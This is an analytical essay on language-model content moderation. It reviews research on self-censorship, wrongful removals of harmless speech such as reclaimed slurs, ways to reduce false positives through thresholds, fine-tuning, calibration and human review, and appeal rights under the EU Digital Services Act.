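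People may censor themselves less when a bot, rather than a human moderator, explains why their post was removed. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, studied 11.8 million removal explanations that Reddit users received between 2021 and 2025. They compared messages from bots with messages from moderators' personal accounts and from moderation teams' shared accounts. They inferred self-censorship from an unusually steep fall in posting, to roughly a sixth of the earlier level or less. The average estimated probability of self-censorship was 7.2 percentage points lower after a bot's message than after one from a personal account, and 8.5 points lower than after one from a team account.

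Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally, which is plausible, but bots also handled different cases. About 55% of bot removals concerned problems such as a new account or too little karma, compared with 15% of removals by personal accounts and 18% by team accounts. Someone told that their account is too new has little reason to feel judged. The difference in people's reactions remained when the researchers looked at each type of violation separately, and it was largest for harmful or illegal content, but cases within a type could still differ.

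The study's measure of compliance is a bigger problem here, because it doesn't show whether people changed how they write. It counts people as compliant if they neither withdrew nor kept having posts removed. That would include both someone who abandoned their dialect and someone who lost a harmless post by mistake and carried on exactly as before. The researchers also identified bots by words such as "bot" or "auto" in their usernames, and most of these bots were older tools.

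In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 97,616 people in 33 subreddits on Reddit to write posts with or without a tool called Post Guidance. The version they tested used keywords and text patterns to warn people about a draft or stop them from submitting it. People with the tool submitted 13% fewer posts but had 5.8% more posts still up after 72 hours. Some apparently abandoned their drafts, while others fixed drafts that moderators would have removed.

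The experiment didn't measure variety. Some rules, such as r/AskReddit's requirement that every title end with a question mark, make posts more alike by design. That kind of uniformity does little harm, because people can still ask almost any question.

### Can moderation bring out more opinions?

Abuse silences people too, so moderation could make a discussion more varied. If one hostile member keeps ten others from posting, removing that member's insults may let those ten take part, even if the hostile member stops posting. People with unusual views or identities would often gain the most, because they tend to attract the most abuse. A lesbian might announce a "dyke ride" only in a community where she trusts the moderators to deal with the replies. A fast model could remove insults before she saw them, which volunteers who check the queue in the evening can't do.

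There is some evidence that moderation can make people more willing to speak. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2026) describes a study in which people discussing mental health were more likely to post, and more willing to share vulnerable messages, in moderated spaces. In another, people were more willing to join a moderated political community than an unmoderated one. On Facebook, other people broke the rules less after a comment was deleted, which also suggests that removing one comment can make a thread less hostile.

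The spiral of silence is the theory that people keep quiet when they believe they are in the minority, which makes their view look even rarer and discourages others who share it. Zhao and colleagues expected active moderation to help people express minority opinions. They analyzed 439 survey responses from 58 members of 12 political subreddits, asking only about opinions that the participants thought their community should allow.

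Participants said they were likely to share 27.9% of the opinions that they believed put them in the minority, and about half of their majority opinions (the paper gives both 47.2% and 52.8%). Contrary to the hypothesis about moderation, higher removal rates went with less willingness to share minority opinions. When the removal rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap in willingness to share majority and minority opinions was 0.31 points wider on a seven-point scale (p = .03).

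This is weak evidence that removals cause silence. With only 12 communities, one or two unusual ones could strongly affect the result, and communities with more fights may both remove more posts and intimidate more people. r/changemyview, a forum for debate, had the highest removal rate, at 41.5% of posts.

The result also doesn't contradict the earlier studies. They compared moderated spaces with unmoderated ones, whereas all 12 of these subreddits removed at least 16% of posts. Some moderation could encourage dissenters, while much heavier moderation could discourage them. Zhao and colleagues looked for this pattern and found only a weak sign of it (p = .07).

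Participants said they would probably upvote 53% of the minority opinions they were unwilling to post, so an analysis of posts alone would miss that support.

### Fear of the audience

Fear of other users may matter more than fear of moderators. In *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) surveyed 390 US social media users about six topics and interviewed 20 of them. People were more likely to stay silent if they had a larger audience or thought fewer of their contacts agreed with them. Among those who posted, people who felt less supported tended to soften their opinions more. One participant, afraid of being called antisemitic, posted milder opinions about Palestine instead of calling for a ceasefire.

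In the survey's open-ended questions about what shaped their posting, 100 people mentioned how they would come across to others, while only 4 mentioned the platform's features or norms. One interviewee did complain that people on YouTube "can't say certain words, or they get punished for it". Wang and colleagues didn't ask people to compare human and automated enforcement, so the survey can't show whether a language model would ease or worsen this fear.

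Social pressure can also push people to express stronger opinions than they hold. One man said he had posted forcefully about Black Lives Matter because his friends expected it, although he had no strong opinion. If many people did this, a community's posts could become more extreme and more alike.

### A simulated cost for unacceptable opinions

Klingborg, Mavor and Stewart (2026), in *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse*, simulated what happens when speech outside an accepted range carries a cost. In their model, 100 simulated people discuss two topics over several decades. Each person treats those with relatively similar opinions as an in-group and everyone else as an out-group. People tend to change what they say when it raises their score:

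*U* = (1 − *s*)[(1 − *g*)*d*ₒ − *g* *d*ᵢ] − *s* *d*ₛ − *c*.

Here *d*ₒ, *d*ᵢ and *d*ₛ are the distances between an opinion and those of the out-group, the in-group and the person's own past posts. The weight *s* is how much people value consistency, and *g* is how much they value fitting in over standing apart from the out-group. The penalty *c* applies to opinions outside the platform's accepted range. A similar penalty, representing reactions such as downvotes, applies to opinions outside the community's current range.

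The researchers wanted to prevent the population from splitting into camps that left the accepted range. Making *c* a hundred times larger prevented at least 80% of these splits. Narrowing the range instead made these splits 83% more common, because opinions could more easily drift out of a narrower range by chance.

The higher penalty reversed existing splits in 52% of cases. But the simulated people often kept their extreme opinions. Each had two identities with separate opinions, and many began to speak from the more moderate one, so the opinions expressed in public became more uniform than the opinions people held.

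Klingborg and colleagues treat consensus as a good outcome, although it also means less variety of opinion. Their simulated platform never punishes an acceptable post by mistake. Wrongful removals might have the same effect as a narrower range on the people affected, but the simulation didn't test that. Its parameters are also hard to estimate from real behavior, so the percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts for any platform.

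### Six million comments and a measurement error

Studies of whether people write more alike can badly mismeasure similarity. In August 2026, Fengming Liu of the University of Chicago reported that conservative Reddit users had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressive users had not. Liu withdrew that claim in November in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026).

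Both versions used 6,056,593 comments by 37,231 people in r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, written between 2019 and 2025. Users in these communities can display a label showing their politics. Liu converted each comment into an embedding and calculated the average similarity between pairs of comments. Conservatives' comments in r/AskConservatives had been growing less similar for years, and that trend seemed to break when ChatGPT was released.

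The measure mostly reflected comment length. The original method averaged the numbers for all the words in a comment, and averaging over more words cancels out more of what makes a comment distinctive. Longer comments therefore look more alike, regardless of their content. When Liu cut the same 20,000 comments from 150 words to 10, their average similarity fell from 0.968 to 0.904, a drop eight times the size of the effect in the first version.

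Conservatives' comments in r/AskConservatives shrank from about 109 words in 2019 to about 61 in 2022, and then their length leveled off. The shortening made the comments seem increasingly varied, and the apparent break in that trend came when the shortening ended. To check this, Liu replaced every comment with a random one of the same length. The resulting series had a correlation of 0.97 with the original.

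For the second version, Liu used an embedding model designed to compare meanings and sorted the comments into five length bands. The new measure is the average similarity within each band, averaged over the five:

*H* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + *h*₄ + *h*₅) / 5.

Because each band counts equally, *H* doesn't rise just because a community starts writing more long comments.

The effect disappeared when length was held fixed. The shift among conservatives in r/AskConservatives after ChatGPT's release was 0.13 standard deviations (p = .45), compared with 0.96 under the old measure. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.21 to 0.48, so even its upper end was half the original effect. The difference between conservatives there and progressives in r/AskALiberal fell from 2.38 standard deviations to 0.04 (p = .98).

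Other checks also failed to support the original claim. Liu tried more than 2,000 other dates as the supposed turning point, and the conservative shift at ChatGPT's release was larger than the shift at only 64% of them. After the release, individual authors became slightly less typical of their group in three of the four groups, with no clear change in the fourth.

One result, for r/AskConservatives, depends on when the data begin. If they begin in 2021 instead of 2019, comments there do become more similar after ChatGPT's release, but the shift is larger among left-wing users (0.85 standard deviations) than conservatives (0.61). Only the left-wing shift remains significant after correcting for multiple tests. Neither starting date supports the claim that conservatives were especially affected.

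Liu found that left-wing and right-wing comments had become more alike on average, but this happened before ChatGPT, and Liu doesn't know why. In r/AskConservatives, the squared distance between the average left-wing and right-wing comment fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022, then stayed flat.

The null result is stronger for some questions than for others. The test for conservatives alone had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.49 standard deviations. The comparison between the two groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 3.5, so it could have missed a moderate one.

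Liu tested the effect of the arrival of ChatGPT, a tool that people can use to write comments. Neither version of the study tested moderation, so neither is evidence about whether automated enforcement makes people write alike.

The measurement error still matters here because moderation can change how long posts are. If a model starts removing one-line jokes, the average remaining comment gets longer, and members would appear to write more alike by Liu's original measure. If people instead respond to removals by writing less, the measure could miss a real loss of variety. Studies that simulate removal have the same problem. If toxic tweets are shorter than others, deleting them could reduce the spread of embeddings partly because of their length.

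### An experiment on whole communities

None of these studies randomly assigned communities to a language model moderator and measured how varied their members' writing was. Such an experiment may not exist yet. The Post Guidance experiment comes closest, but it randomized people within the same communities. Both groups read and replied to the same posts, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when everyone in a community faces the same enforcement.

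A better experiment would recruit communities that want a language model moderator and randomly choose which get it first. The others would keep their existing moderation for, say, six months, so nobody would lose protection. Reddit could have done this easily when it extended Rules Hub to moderators who had signed up for early access.

The researchers would save every submitted post, including those the model removed. If only the visible posts became more alike, the model would be narrowing the discussion by deleting posts. If the submitted posts also became more alike, people would be changing what they wrote, or different people would be posting. The researchers could distinguish between those two explanations by following the same people over time.

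The model should also score posts in the waiting communities without acting on them. Researchers could then compare people who lost a harmless post with similar people whose harmless post the model would have removed. A third group of communities could send the model's flags to human moderators to show whether automatic removal itself makes a difference.

Researchers would need more than one measure of variety. They could compare embeddings of posts of similar length, using equal numbers of posts and authors from each community, and repeat Liu's test with random comments of the same length. People who know the communities would need to label opinions and dialect, since embeddings can miss both. Surveys before and after enforcement is automated could ask members, including those who had left, what they had decided not to post.

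The experiment would need many communities, because a million posts from 20 communities still provide only 20 independent cases. Each group needs about 16/*d*² communities for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between the two groups at the 5% significance level. That is 64 per group for a difference of half a standard deviation and about 178 for a difference of 0.3. Measuring each community's variety beforehand would reduce these numbers, especially if variety is normally stable from month to month.

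## What reduces wrongful removals before they happen?

The quickest way to reduce wrongful removals is to raise the score at which a model removes a post, but this also lets more abuse through. Suppose a model scores 1,000 posts in the cycling community, of which 50 break a rule (the numbers are invented):

| The model removes posts scoring at least | Rule-breaking posts removed | Rule-breaking posts missed | Harmless posts removed |
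|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 35 | 15 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 7 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 47 | 3 | 200 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would save 65 harmless posts from removal and leave up 23 more that break a rule. The model would be no better at telling the two kinds apart. Some of the more elaborate remedies also do little more than a different threshold would.

### Training on a community's own decisions

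A community with years of human moderation has thousands of examples of what its moderators remove. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's weights to fit such examples. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models for 15 large subreddits, using 8,000 comments from each. They compared these models with larger ones that were given the same rules and context but had not been trained on the community's decisions.

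On average, fine-tuning improved accuracy but increased false positives. Mistral NeMo, the best of the fine-tuned small models, agreed with moderators on 78% of test comments, compared with 66% for GPT-4o (August 2024 version). It caught 78% of violations, while GPT-4o caught 45%. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 22% of the comments that moderators had left up, compared with about 14% for GPT-4o.

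r/changemyview did better. There, the fine-tuned model wrongly flagged about 10% of comments and caught 94% of violations, while GPT-4o wrongly flagged 17% and caught 70%. r/politics and r/science also improved on both counts. In the other 12 subreddits, the fine-tuned model caught more violations but wrongly flagged more comments.

Even in r/changemyview, the small models were too quick to flag short comments. They flagged "Very succinctly stated", a reply to a comment of more than 300 words, but all three larger models did not flag it. The small models also wrongly flagged ten comments containing links. Some other apparent mistakes concerned the "delta", which members award to someone who changes their mind. Moderators had removed nearly identical comments in the training data, so Zhan and colleagues concluded that the models had flagged these comments correctly and the moderators had missed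 them. The violations that the small models missed often concerned wars, political controversies or gender fluidity, and the larger models caught them.

Zhan and colleagues recommend larger models for automatic removal, because they produce fewer false positives, and fine-tuned models for filling a review queue. Using the larger models for automatic removal is risky, because half of the test comments were violations, a much higher share than many communities would see. In a community where only 5% of comments are violations, about one in seven of GPT-4o's flags would be correct.

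New communities have no past decisions to train on. In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) combined models trained on seven subreddits to moderate 30 others. In one version, software compares each new comment with comments from the seven subreddits, gives more weight to the models from the most similar subreddits, and adds up the votes. GPT-4o then writes moderators a note on how the models voted, and the note can recommend review if the models disagreed.

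The best version of the system had an F1 score of 0.72. GPT-4o alone scored 0.52, but flagging every comment would have scored 0.67. One version caught 73% of violations with a precision of 0.63, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 43% of compliant comments. GPT-4o caught 38% of violations and wrongly flagged about 8% of compliant comments. Both were right about 65% of the time, so this version did roughly what GPT-4o might have done with a lower threshold for flagging. Goyal and colleagues describe their system as over-aggressive.

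*Asking for It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2026) presents ModQ, a small model that reads a comment along with the community's full list of rules and picks the rule that the comment breaks, if any. The researchers trained it on Reddit and on Lemmy, an open-source alternative with public moderation logs. During training, they shuffled the rules and sometimes deleted one so that the model couldn't just memorize their positions.

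When ModQ is wrong, it often labels a violation as safe, especially under rules about civility, content or format. This tendency protects harmless posts but lets more abuse through. On Lemmy, its F1 score was 0.87 for safe comments and 0.86 for violations. The safe comments were a random sample, so many were probably easier to judge than PluRule's safe comments, which came from the same threads as violations. ModQ did worse on communities and rules absent from its training data, but it still beat earlier systems on most types of rule.

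A model trained on past removals can also learn the moderators' prejudices and the mistakes they made when overworked. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites research showing that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgment. Suppose moderators wrongly removed 10% of harmless posts in African American English. A model that copied this habit would score higher on a test built from their decisions than one that treated those posts fairly. High agreement with moderators therefore can't show that fine-tuning has reduced this kind of wrongful removal. Zhan and colleagues warn that moderators could also deliberately train a model to target particular users or groups.

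One safeguard is to check moderators' past decisions before training a model on them. Samory and colleagues suggest that mismatches between ModQ's answers and moderators' actions could reveal inconsistent enforcement or bias. A community could ask dialect speakers to help recheck the removals for which ModQ finds no broken rule, and leave the mistaken ones out of the training data.

### Showing the model similar past cases

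An operator can also use past decisions without retraining the model. When a post arrives, software finds the most similar earlier posts and adds them to the prompt, along with what moderators decided. Mazzoni and Failla tested this in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (October 2026) with two new models, Jev and Laya. These read text as a language model does, but return a choice or a probability directly instead of writing an answer.

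The researchers gave each model the five most similar past cases. In PluRule's six largest communities, the share of violations that Jev matched to the right rule rose from 37% to 62%. The share of compliant comments it cleared barely changed, going from 68.3% to 67.8%. The past cases therefore helped Jev identify violations but did not reduce its false positives.

The two models responded very differently on OLID, a collection of 14,046 tweets that annotators labeled offensive or not. The rates for harmless tweets below are calculated from the published precision, detection rate and share flagged.

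| Model | Harmless tweets flagged | Offensive tweets caught | Ranking score (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 33% | 76% | 0.79 |
| Jev with past cases | 25% | 72% | 0.82 |
| Laya alone | 20% | 63% | 0.80 |
| Laya with past cases | 66% | 91% | 0.70 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen offensive tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can distinguish an improvement in how well a model ranks tweets from a change in how often it flags them.

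Four invented posts show the difference. The model flags anything above 0.5:

| Post | Without past cases | Better judgment | Higher scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain joke (harmless) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| "Dyke ride" invitation (harmless) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Open insult | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Veiled insult | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Without past cases, the model flags the joke and misses the veiled insult. With better judgment, it flags only the two insults. In the last column, every score has risen by 0.20, so the model flags both insults and both harmless posts. The order of the posts hasn't changed, and raising the threshold to 0.7 would restore the original decisions.

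Jev's results on OLID resemble those in the middle column, though the improvement was much smaller. Laya's were worse than those in the last column, because its ranking got worse and it flagged more than twice as many posts. Changing the threshold can't improve the ranking. On Bluesky posts, past cases improved Laya's ranking from 0.66 to 0.72, but its accuracy fell from 62% to 51% because it flagged too many safe posts.

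The choice of cases probably matters. When Zhan and colleagues gave GPT-4o two or four randomly chosen examples, its accuracy changed little and sometimes fell. But choosing similar cases could increase wrongful removals of unusual speech. If a community has seen few friendly uses of "dyke", the five posts most similar to the "dyke ride" invitation might all be insults that moderators removed.

Past cases can carry old prejudices into new decisions, as Mazzoni and Failla acknowledge. But those prejudices are easier to find here than in a fine-tuned model, because a moderator can see which five cases the model received. The moderator can then delete a bad case without retraining the model.

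### Sending uncertain posts to people

A platform can act automatically on the model's confident classifications and send the uncertain ones to a person. Suppose the cycling community automatically removes posts scoring 0.9 or more and queues those between 0.5 and 0.9. Its moderators would check 88 posts, 65 of them harmless. If the moderators judged every post correctly, the community would remove the same 43 violations as with a single threshold of 0.5, but only 5 harmless posts instead of 70. At 30 seconds per post, checking would take 44 minutes. A platform with a million posts and the same mix of scores would need about 730 hours.

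This works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. It also helps if the model is calibrated, meaning that decisions it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open general-purpose models, all from 2024 or earlier, on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks and found that all six were overconfident.

Hu reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 with temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number, *T*. If *p* is the original probability that a post is harmful, the new one is

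*p*′ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*T*)).

For example, a *T* of 3 lowers a confidence of 95% to 73%. The model would still flag the post because 73% is above 50%, but a platform that automates only decisions above 80% would send it to a person. The posts' ranking by confidence doesn't change, so a team that reviews the least confident tenth would see the same posts as before.

Sending the least confident half of decisions to people lowered the error rate among the rest for every model, but much further for some than for others. Mazzoni and Failla found a similar contrast between Jev and Laya. In the six PluRule communities, Jev was right 65% of the time overall and 80% of the time when its confidence was at least 0.8. It reached that level in 45% of its decisions, so people would have had to make the other 55%. Laya reached it in 2% of decisions, and half of those were wrong.

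If reviewers see only the cases a model is unsure about, they never see its confident mistakes. In the dialect tests by Lucas and colleagues, most of the new false positives came with more than 95% confidence, so a system like the cycling community's could remove such posts automatically. Confident mistakes can also let abuse through. In Hu's tests, OLMo 2 7B wrongly flagged only 10% of harmless items but missed 54% of harmful ones, and nobody would review the ones it confidently called safe. Reviewing every flagged post that contains a reclaimed slur, however confident the model is, would protect some people whom a confidence threshold doesn't protect.

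Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to predict when the moderating model is wrong. It uses the moderating model's probabilities, its stated confidence and whether its output cites a lack of evidence or an unclear policy. Posts that lack evidence, as the chain joke would without its thread, go to senior reviewers. When the policy has a gap, as it would for a reclaimed slur under a rule that doesn't mention reclamation, the system prompts someone to rewrite it. Most of the researchers work for the company Zefr, and they report better trade-offs between accuracy and cost than with existing methods.

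How many posts to review depends on what a mistake costs. The total cost is

*C* = *mE* + *rR*,

where *E* is the number of mistakes that nobody reviews, *R* is the number of posts reviewed, and *m* and *r* are the costs of one mistake and one review. Review is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above *r*/*m*. Bachar and colleagues set this ratio at about 0.64, so a post would need a 64% chance of being misjudged. (Their own formula counts the benefit of catching a mistake twice, which lowers the bar to 32%.)

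The estimate of *m* is based on the business a platform loses when customers leave over undetected mistakes, and it omits the harm a wrongful removal does to the writer. A platform that valued avoiding a mistake at ten times the cost of a review would review any decision with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

### Do reviewers just agree with the model?

Human review prevents few wrongful removals if reviewers mostly accept the model's decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a more favorable view of AI.

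Experienced moderators may be less likely to defer to the model. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of this kind of deference and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic work. Volunteer moderators know their communities, which should help, but when the queue is long they have a reason to accept the model's answer and move on.

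In the cycling community, if moderators accepted a fifth of the model's wrong flags, they would remove 13 of the 65 harmless posts in the queue. Total wrongful removals would rise from 5 to 18, still far fewer than 70. The community could reduce deference by making approval as quick as removal, or by hiding the model's verdict until the moderator has decided.

### Holding, labeling and advising

Holding a post until a moderator approves it is milder than removing it, but only if someone reviews it soon. An invitation to a Sunday ride is useless if it is approved on Monday. A warning label keeps the post available, so a mistake does less damage, but real abuse also stays up. A wrong label can also be hurtful, such as a hate speech warning on a lesbian's invitation to other lesbians.

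Warning authors before they post leaves the decision to them. Samory and colleagues suggest that a system like ModQ could point out a likely violation while someone is typing, much as a spell-checker does. The Post Guidance experiment on Reddit showed that such warnings can increase the number of posts that stay up, even though people submit fewer. But a wrong warning can make someone abandon a harmless draft, which no count of removals would include.

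Das, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Mod-Guide*, built an advice tool with members of Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma minorities. Twenty-two people collected 132 examples of speech they found insensitive, often without slurs or open hostility, and explained why. When someone enters a draft, the tool retrieves relevant explanations and gives them to GPT-4, which comments on the draft in Bengali and can suggest different wording.

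One post told people who wanted the army out of the hills, where many Chakma live, that they didn't realize how little they knew. On its own, GPT-4 found nothing wrong with it. When given the community's explanations, it said the post could seem dismissive and suggested inviting the other side to talk. A Chakma expert found this response more insightful and accurate. But the suggested version states the author's political opinion much more weakly. The author can reject this advice, but a moderation model that removed posts on the same grounds would suppress legitimate speech.

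Two experts and 15 users evaluated Mod-Guide's feedback, but only on posts that community members had already called insensitive, so the study can't show how often the tool would criticize a harmless draft. The tool also missed some abuse. In one post, it flagged an offensive term for Indigenous people but missed a sexual vulgarity aimed at Indigenous women. Even when the advice is right, someone who wants to insult people can ignore it, so a community would still need a way to remove the post.

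## Do appeals recover wrongly removed speech?

Over about two years, online platforms in the EU reversed almost 50 million of their own moderation decisions after users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users challenged 165 million decisions about posts and accounts through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

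Appeals clearly can correct many mistakes. But these figures don't show what share of wrongful removals appeals correct, because they leave out people who lose a harmless post and don't appeal.

### Two groups, one reversal rate

Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups (the numbers are invented). The first group appeals 10% of these removals and the second appeals 3%. Half of all appeals succeed.

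| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 100 | 30 |
| Posts restored | 50 | 15 |
| Published reversal rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share of wrongful removals recovered | 5% | 1.5% |

The platform would publish a reversal rate of 50% for both groups, although one got back more than three times as many posts as the other. Better reviewers couldn't close this gap, because the second group would recover only 30 posts even if all its appeals succeeded.

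People with unusual speech might appeal less often. A second-language writer may not understand the removal notice, and a gay user may not want to explain a joke to a stranger. Platforms' published figures don't break appeals down by kind of user, so the size of any such gap is unknown.

Appeal rates can differ for reasons unrelated to how often a platform errs. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews disputes between EU users and platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that it received more eligible disputes from Belgium than from Germany, which has about seven times as many people. One likely reason is that a Belgian organization files disputes in bulk. Most of that organization's cases are about hateful posts that platforms left up, but similar help with filing could presumably increase appeals against removals.

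Reversal rates also depend on which cases people appeal. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, approved 3,488 user appeals and rejected 3,935 in the EU in the second half of 2025, not counting duplicates. That is a reversal rate of 47%, compared with 30% for all platforms. Tumblr may make more mistakes than other platforms, or its users may appeal only when they have a strong case.

### Six steps to a restored post

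Suppose that on Thursday a model removes the invitation to Sunday's "dyke ride". The invitation's author can get it back only if she learns of the removal, understands the reason and has a way to object, and if someone with the power to overturn the decision does so before Sunday. The community also has to fix whatever caused the mistake, or the model will remove next month's invitation too.

The appeals process can fail at the start if authors aren't told about a removal. Reddit's new automatic notices, for example, don't cover comments or anything Automod removed, so some authors may find out only when a friend asks about the missing post.

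Platforms' reasons for removing posts are often too vague for users to contest. GFF, a German civil rights organization, argues in a complaint against Instagram that users often can't tell why the platform removed a post or suspended an account, and that asking for clarification seldom helps. The complaint presents only one side, but the obstacle it describes is real. If the only reason given is "hateful conduct", the person who wrote the invitation can't be sure that the word "dyke" led to its removal.

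The form of the appeal also matters. A text box would let her explain that she is inviting friends and that they all use the word, while a button marked "disagree" would give the reviewer no new information. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) compared several appeal designs in a large online experiment and found that none made automated decisions seem fairer to people than offering no appeal. The experiment measured how people felt about the process, so a design that didn't seem fairer could still restore more posts.

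Reviewers often see little more than the first moderator saw. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for trust and safety workers, explains that platforms commonly use the same tools and systems for both reviews. This keeps decisions consistent, which matters because a platform can end up repeatedly restoring and revoking the same penalty if the two processes disagree too much. But a reviewer who misreads "dyke" the same way the first moderator did will make the same wrong decision.

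Many appeals are also too slow to help. Discourse, the forum software company, reviews appeals on its own support forum within seven days. With that delay, a post about a bike ride on Sunday could be restored after the ride, though advice about chain wear would still be useful.

The last step, correction, can repeat the inequality between the two groups in the example. If the platform retrains its model on successful appeals, it will have 50 corrected examples from the first group and 15 from the second, so the model will probably improve more for the group that already appeals more.

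### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires most of these steps. The Act is in force (EUR-Lex, 2026).

Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), requires a company that hosts posts to give the author a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it removes, hides or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must set out the facts and the rule that the company relied on, any use of automation, and how to contest the decision. Bulk commercial spam is exempt, and so are cases where the company has no contact details for the author.

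Article 20 requires platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after they tell someone about a decision. If a complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which platforms may not make "solely on the basis of automated means".

How much human work this requires is debatable. Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal commentary site, published an argument that people may only need to supervise the complaint system as a whole. The argument rests partly on the Act's preamble, which subjects "systems" rather than individual complaints to human review. This reading fits the supervision requirement, but it fits the ban on purely automated decisions less well. If a model rejects 10,000 complaints and a manager reads the weekly totals, each rejection still seems purely automated.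 A stricter reading would require a person to review each complaint, but an employee might satisfy it by clicking "agree" 10,000 times, which would not protect anyone.

Under Article 21, users can take a dispute to a certified outside body, free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision. Users can go to court at any point.

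The Act also requires platforms to publish the number of complaints, the grounds for them, the median time to a decision and the number of reversals, along with indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. Readers could not tell from this information whether one group appeals less than another.

Platforms don't always meet these duties. The accounting firm KPMG compared the audits required by the Act and found that internal complaint handling was among the duties with the most negative opinions from auditors. Companies that fall short face fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), a note by the law firm RPC on the Commission's preliminary findings about appeals.

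### Are volunteer-run communities covered?

Small companies don't have to offer an internal complaints process or take part in outside dispute settlement, unless their platform has enough users to count as "very large". The EU generally defines a small company as one with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets. If a three-person company runs the cycling forum, it must explain why it removed a post, but it doesn't have to consider an appeal.

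Reddit is far too big for that exemption. It is less clear whether its duties extend to removals by volunteer moderators. The Act defines content moderation as something that "providers" do, and the duty to give reasons covers breaches of the provider's own terms. A volunteer who removes a post for breaking a cycling subreddit's ban on sales is arguably enforcing the community's rule rather than Reddit's.

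One could reasonably argue, however, that Reddit imposes the restriction, because its software carries out the removal and, with Rules Hub, it also supplies the model that judges the post. Article 17 applies "regardless of why or how" the provider imposed a restriction, but that phrase doesn't settle whether the provider imposed it.

Whether appeals work matters for a large number of posts. Reddit has reported that volunteer moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments in a single reporting period, 68.6% of them through automated tools. That is about 56 million automated removals, although many were for things like formatting and most may have been correct.

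A company or charity that hosts a site isn't exempt from the Digital Services Act just because volunteers govern the site. Volunteers write and govern Wikipedia, but Le Taurillon's *Wikipedia and the Digital Services Act* points out that it is one of the Act's very large platforms, so the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts it, has legal duties. Those duties don't necessarily make every volunteer's deletion the foundation's decision in law.

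Someone whose post is removed from a subreddit usually has to message its volunteer moderators to appeal. If the subreddit has only one active moderator, that person may be the only one available to review their own decision, or the decision of a model whose prompt they wrote.

### Europe's outside dispute bodies

Outside review finds many mistakes, but it reaches very few people. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes about six platforms, and about 12,400 were eligible:

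| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of their post | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| A harmful post left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of their account | over 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 52% can't be used as an error rate for all removals, because people who take a dispute this far probably have better cases than most. It also represents only about 300 posts, while platforms reverse millions of decisions themselves.

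The body overruled platforms in 35 of 77 cases about removals under hate speech rules, the category most relevant to reclaimed slurs. It overruled them more often, in 1,006 of 1,433 cases, when someone complained that a platform had left hate speech up. Appeals can therefore also remedy under-enforcement. The comparison doesn't show that platforms remove too little hate speech overall, because organizations that campaign against hate submitted many of the complaints about content left up and presumably chose clear examples.

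Appeals Centre Europe made 72% of its decisions without seeing the content. When a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the body can decide for the user by default, and it did so 7,378 times. Counting these defaults as wins gives users a very misleading success rate of 88%, because a default decision involves no judgment about the post or account and the platform can ignore it. Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension cases on Facebook and Instagram.

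Even a decision on the merits may not restore anything. Platforms don't consistently report whether they have complied, so the body can't say how many of the 300 or so posts they restored. Decisions also took 65 days on average. A Czech photographer disputed the removal of an artistic nude in December 2025, and Meta restored it in March 2026. Such a delay may not reduce a photograph's value, but a comment in an argument usually loses value within a week.

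The body judges whether a platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions based on human rights. An appeal may therefore fail when a post was removed because the policy itself is too broad.

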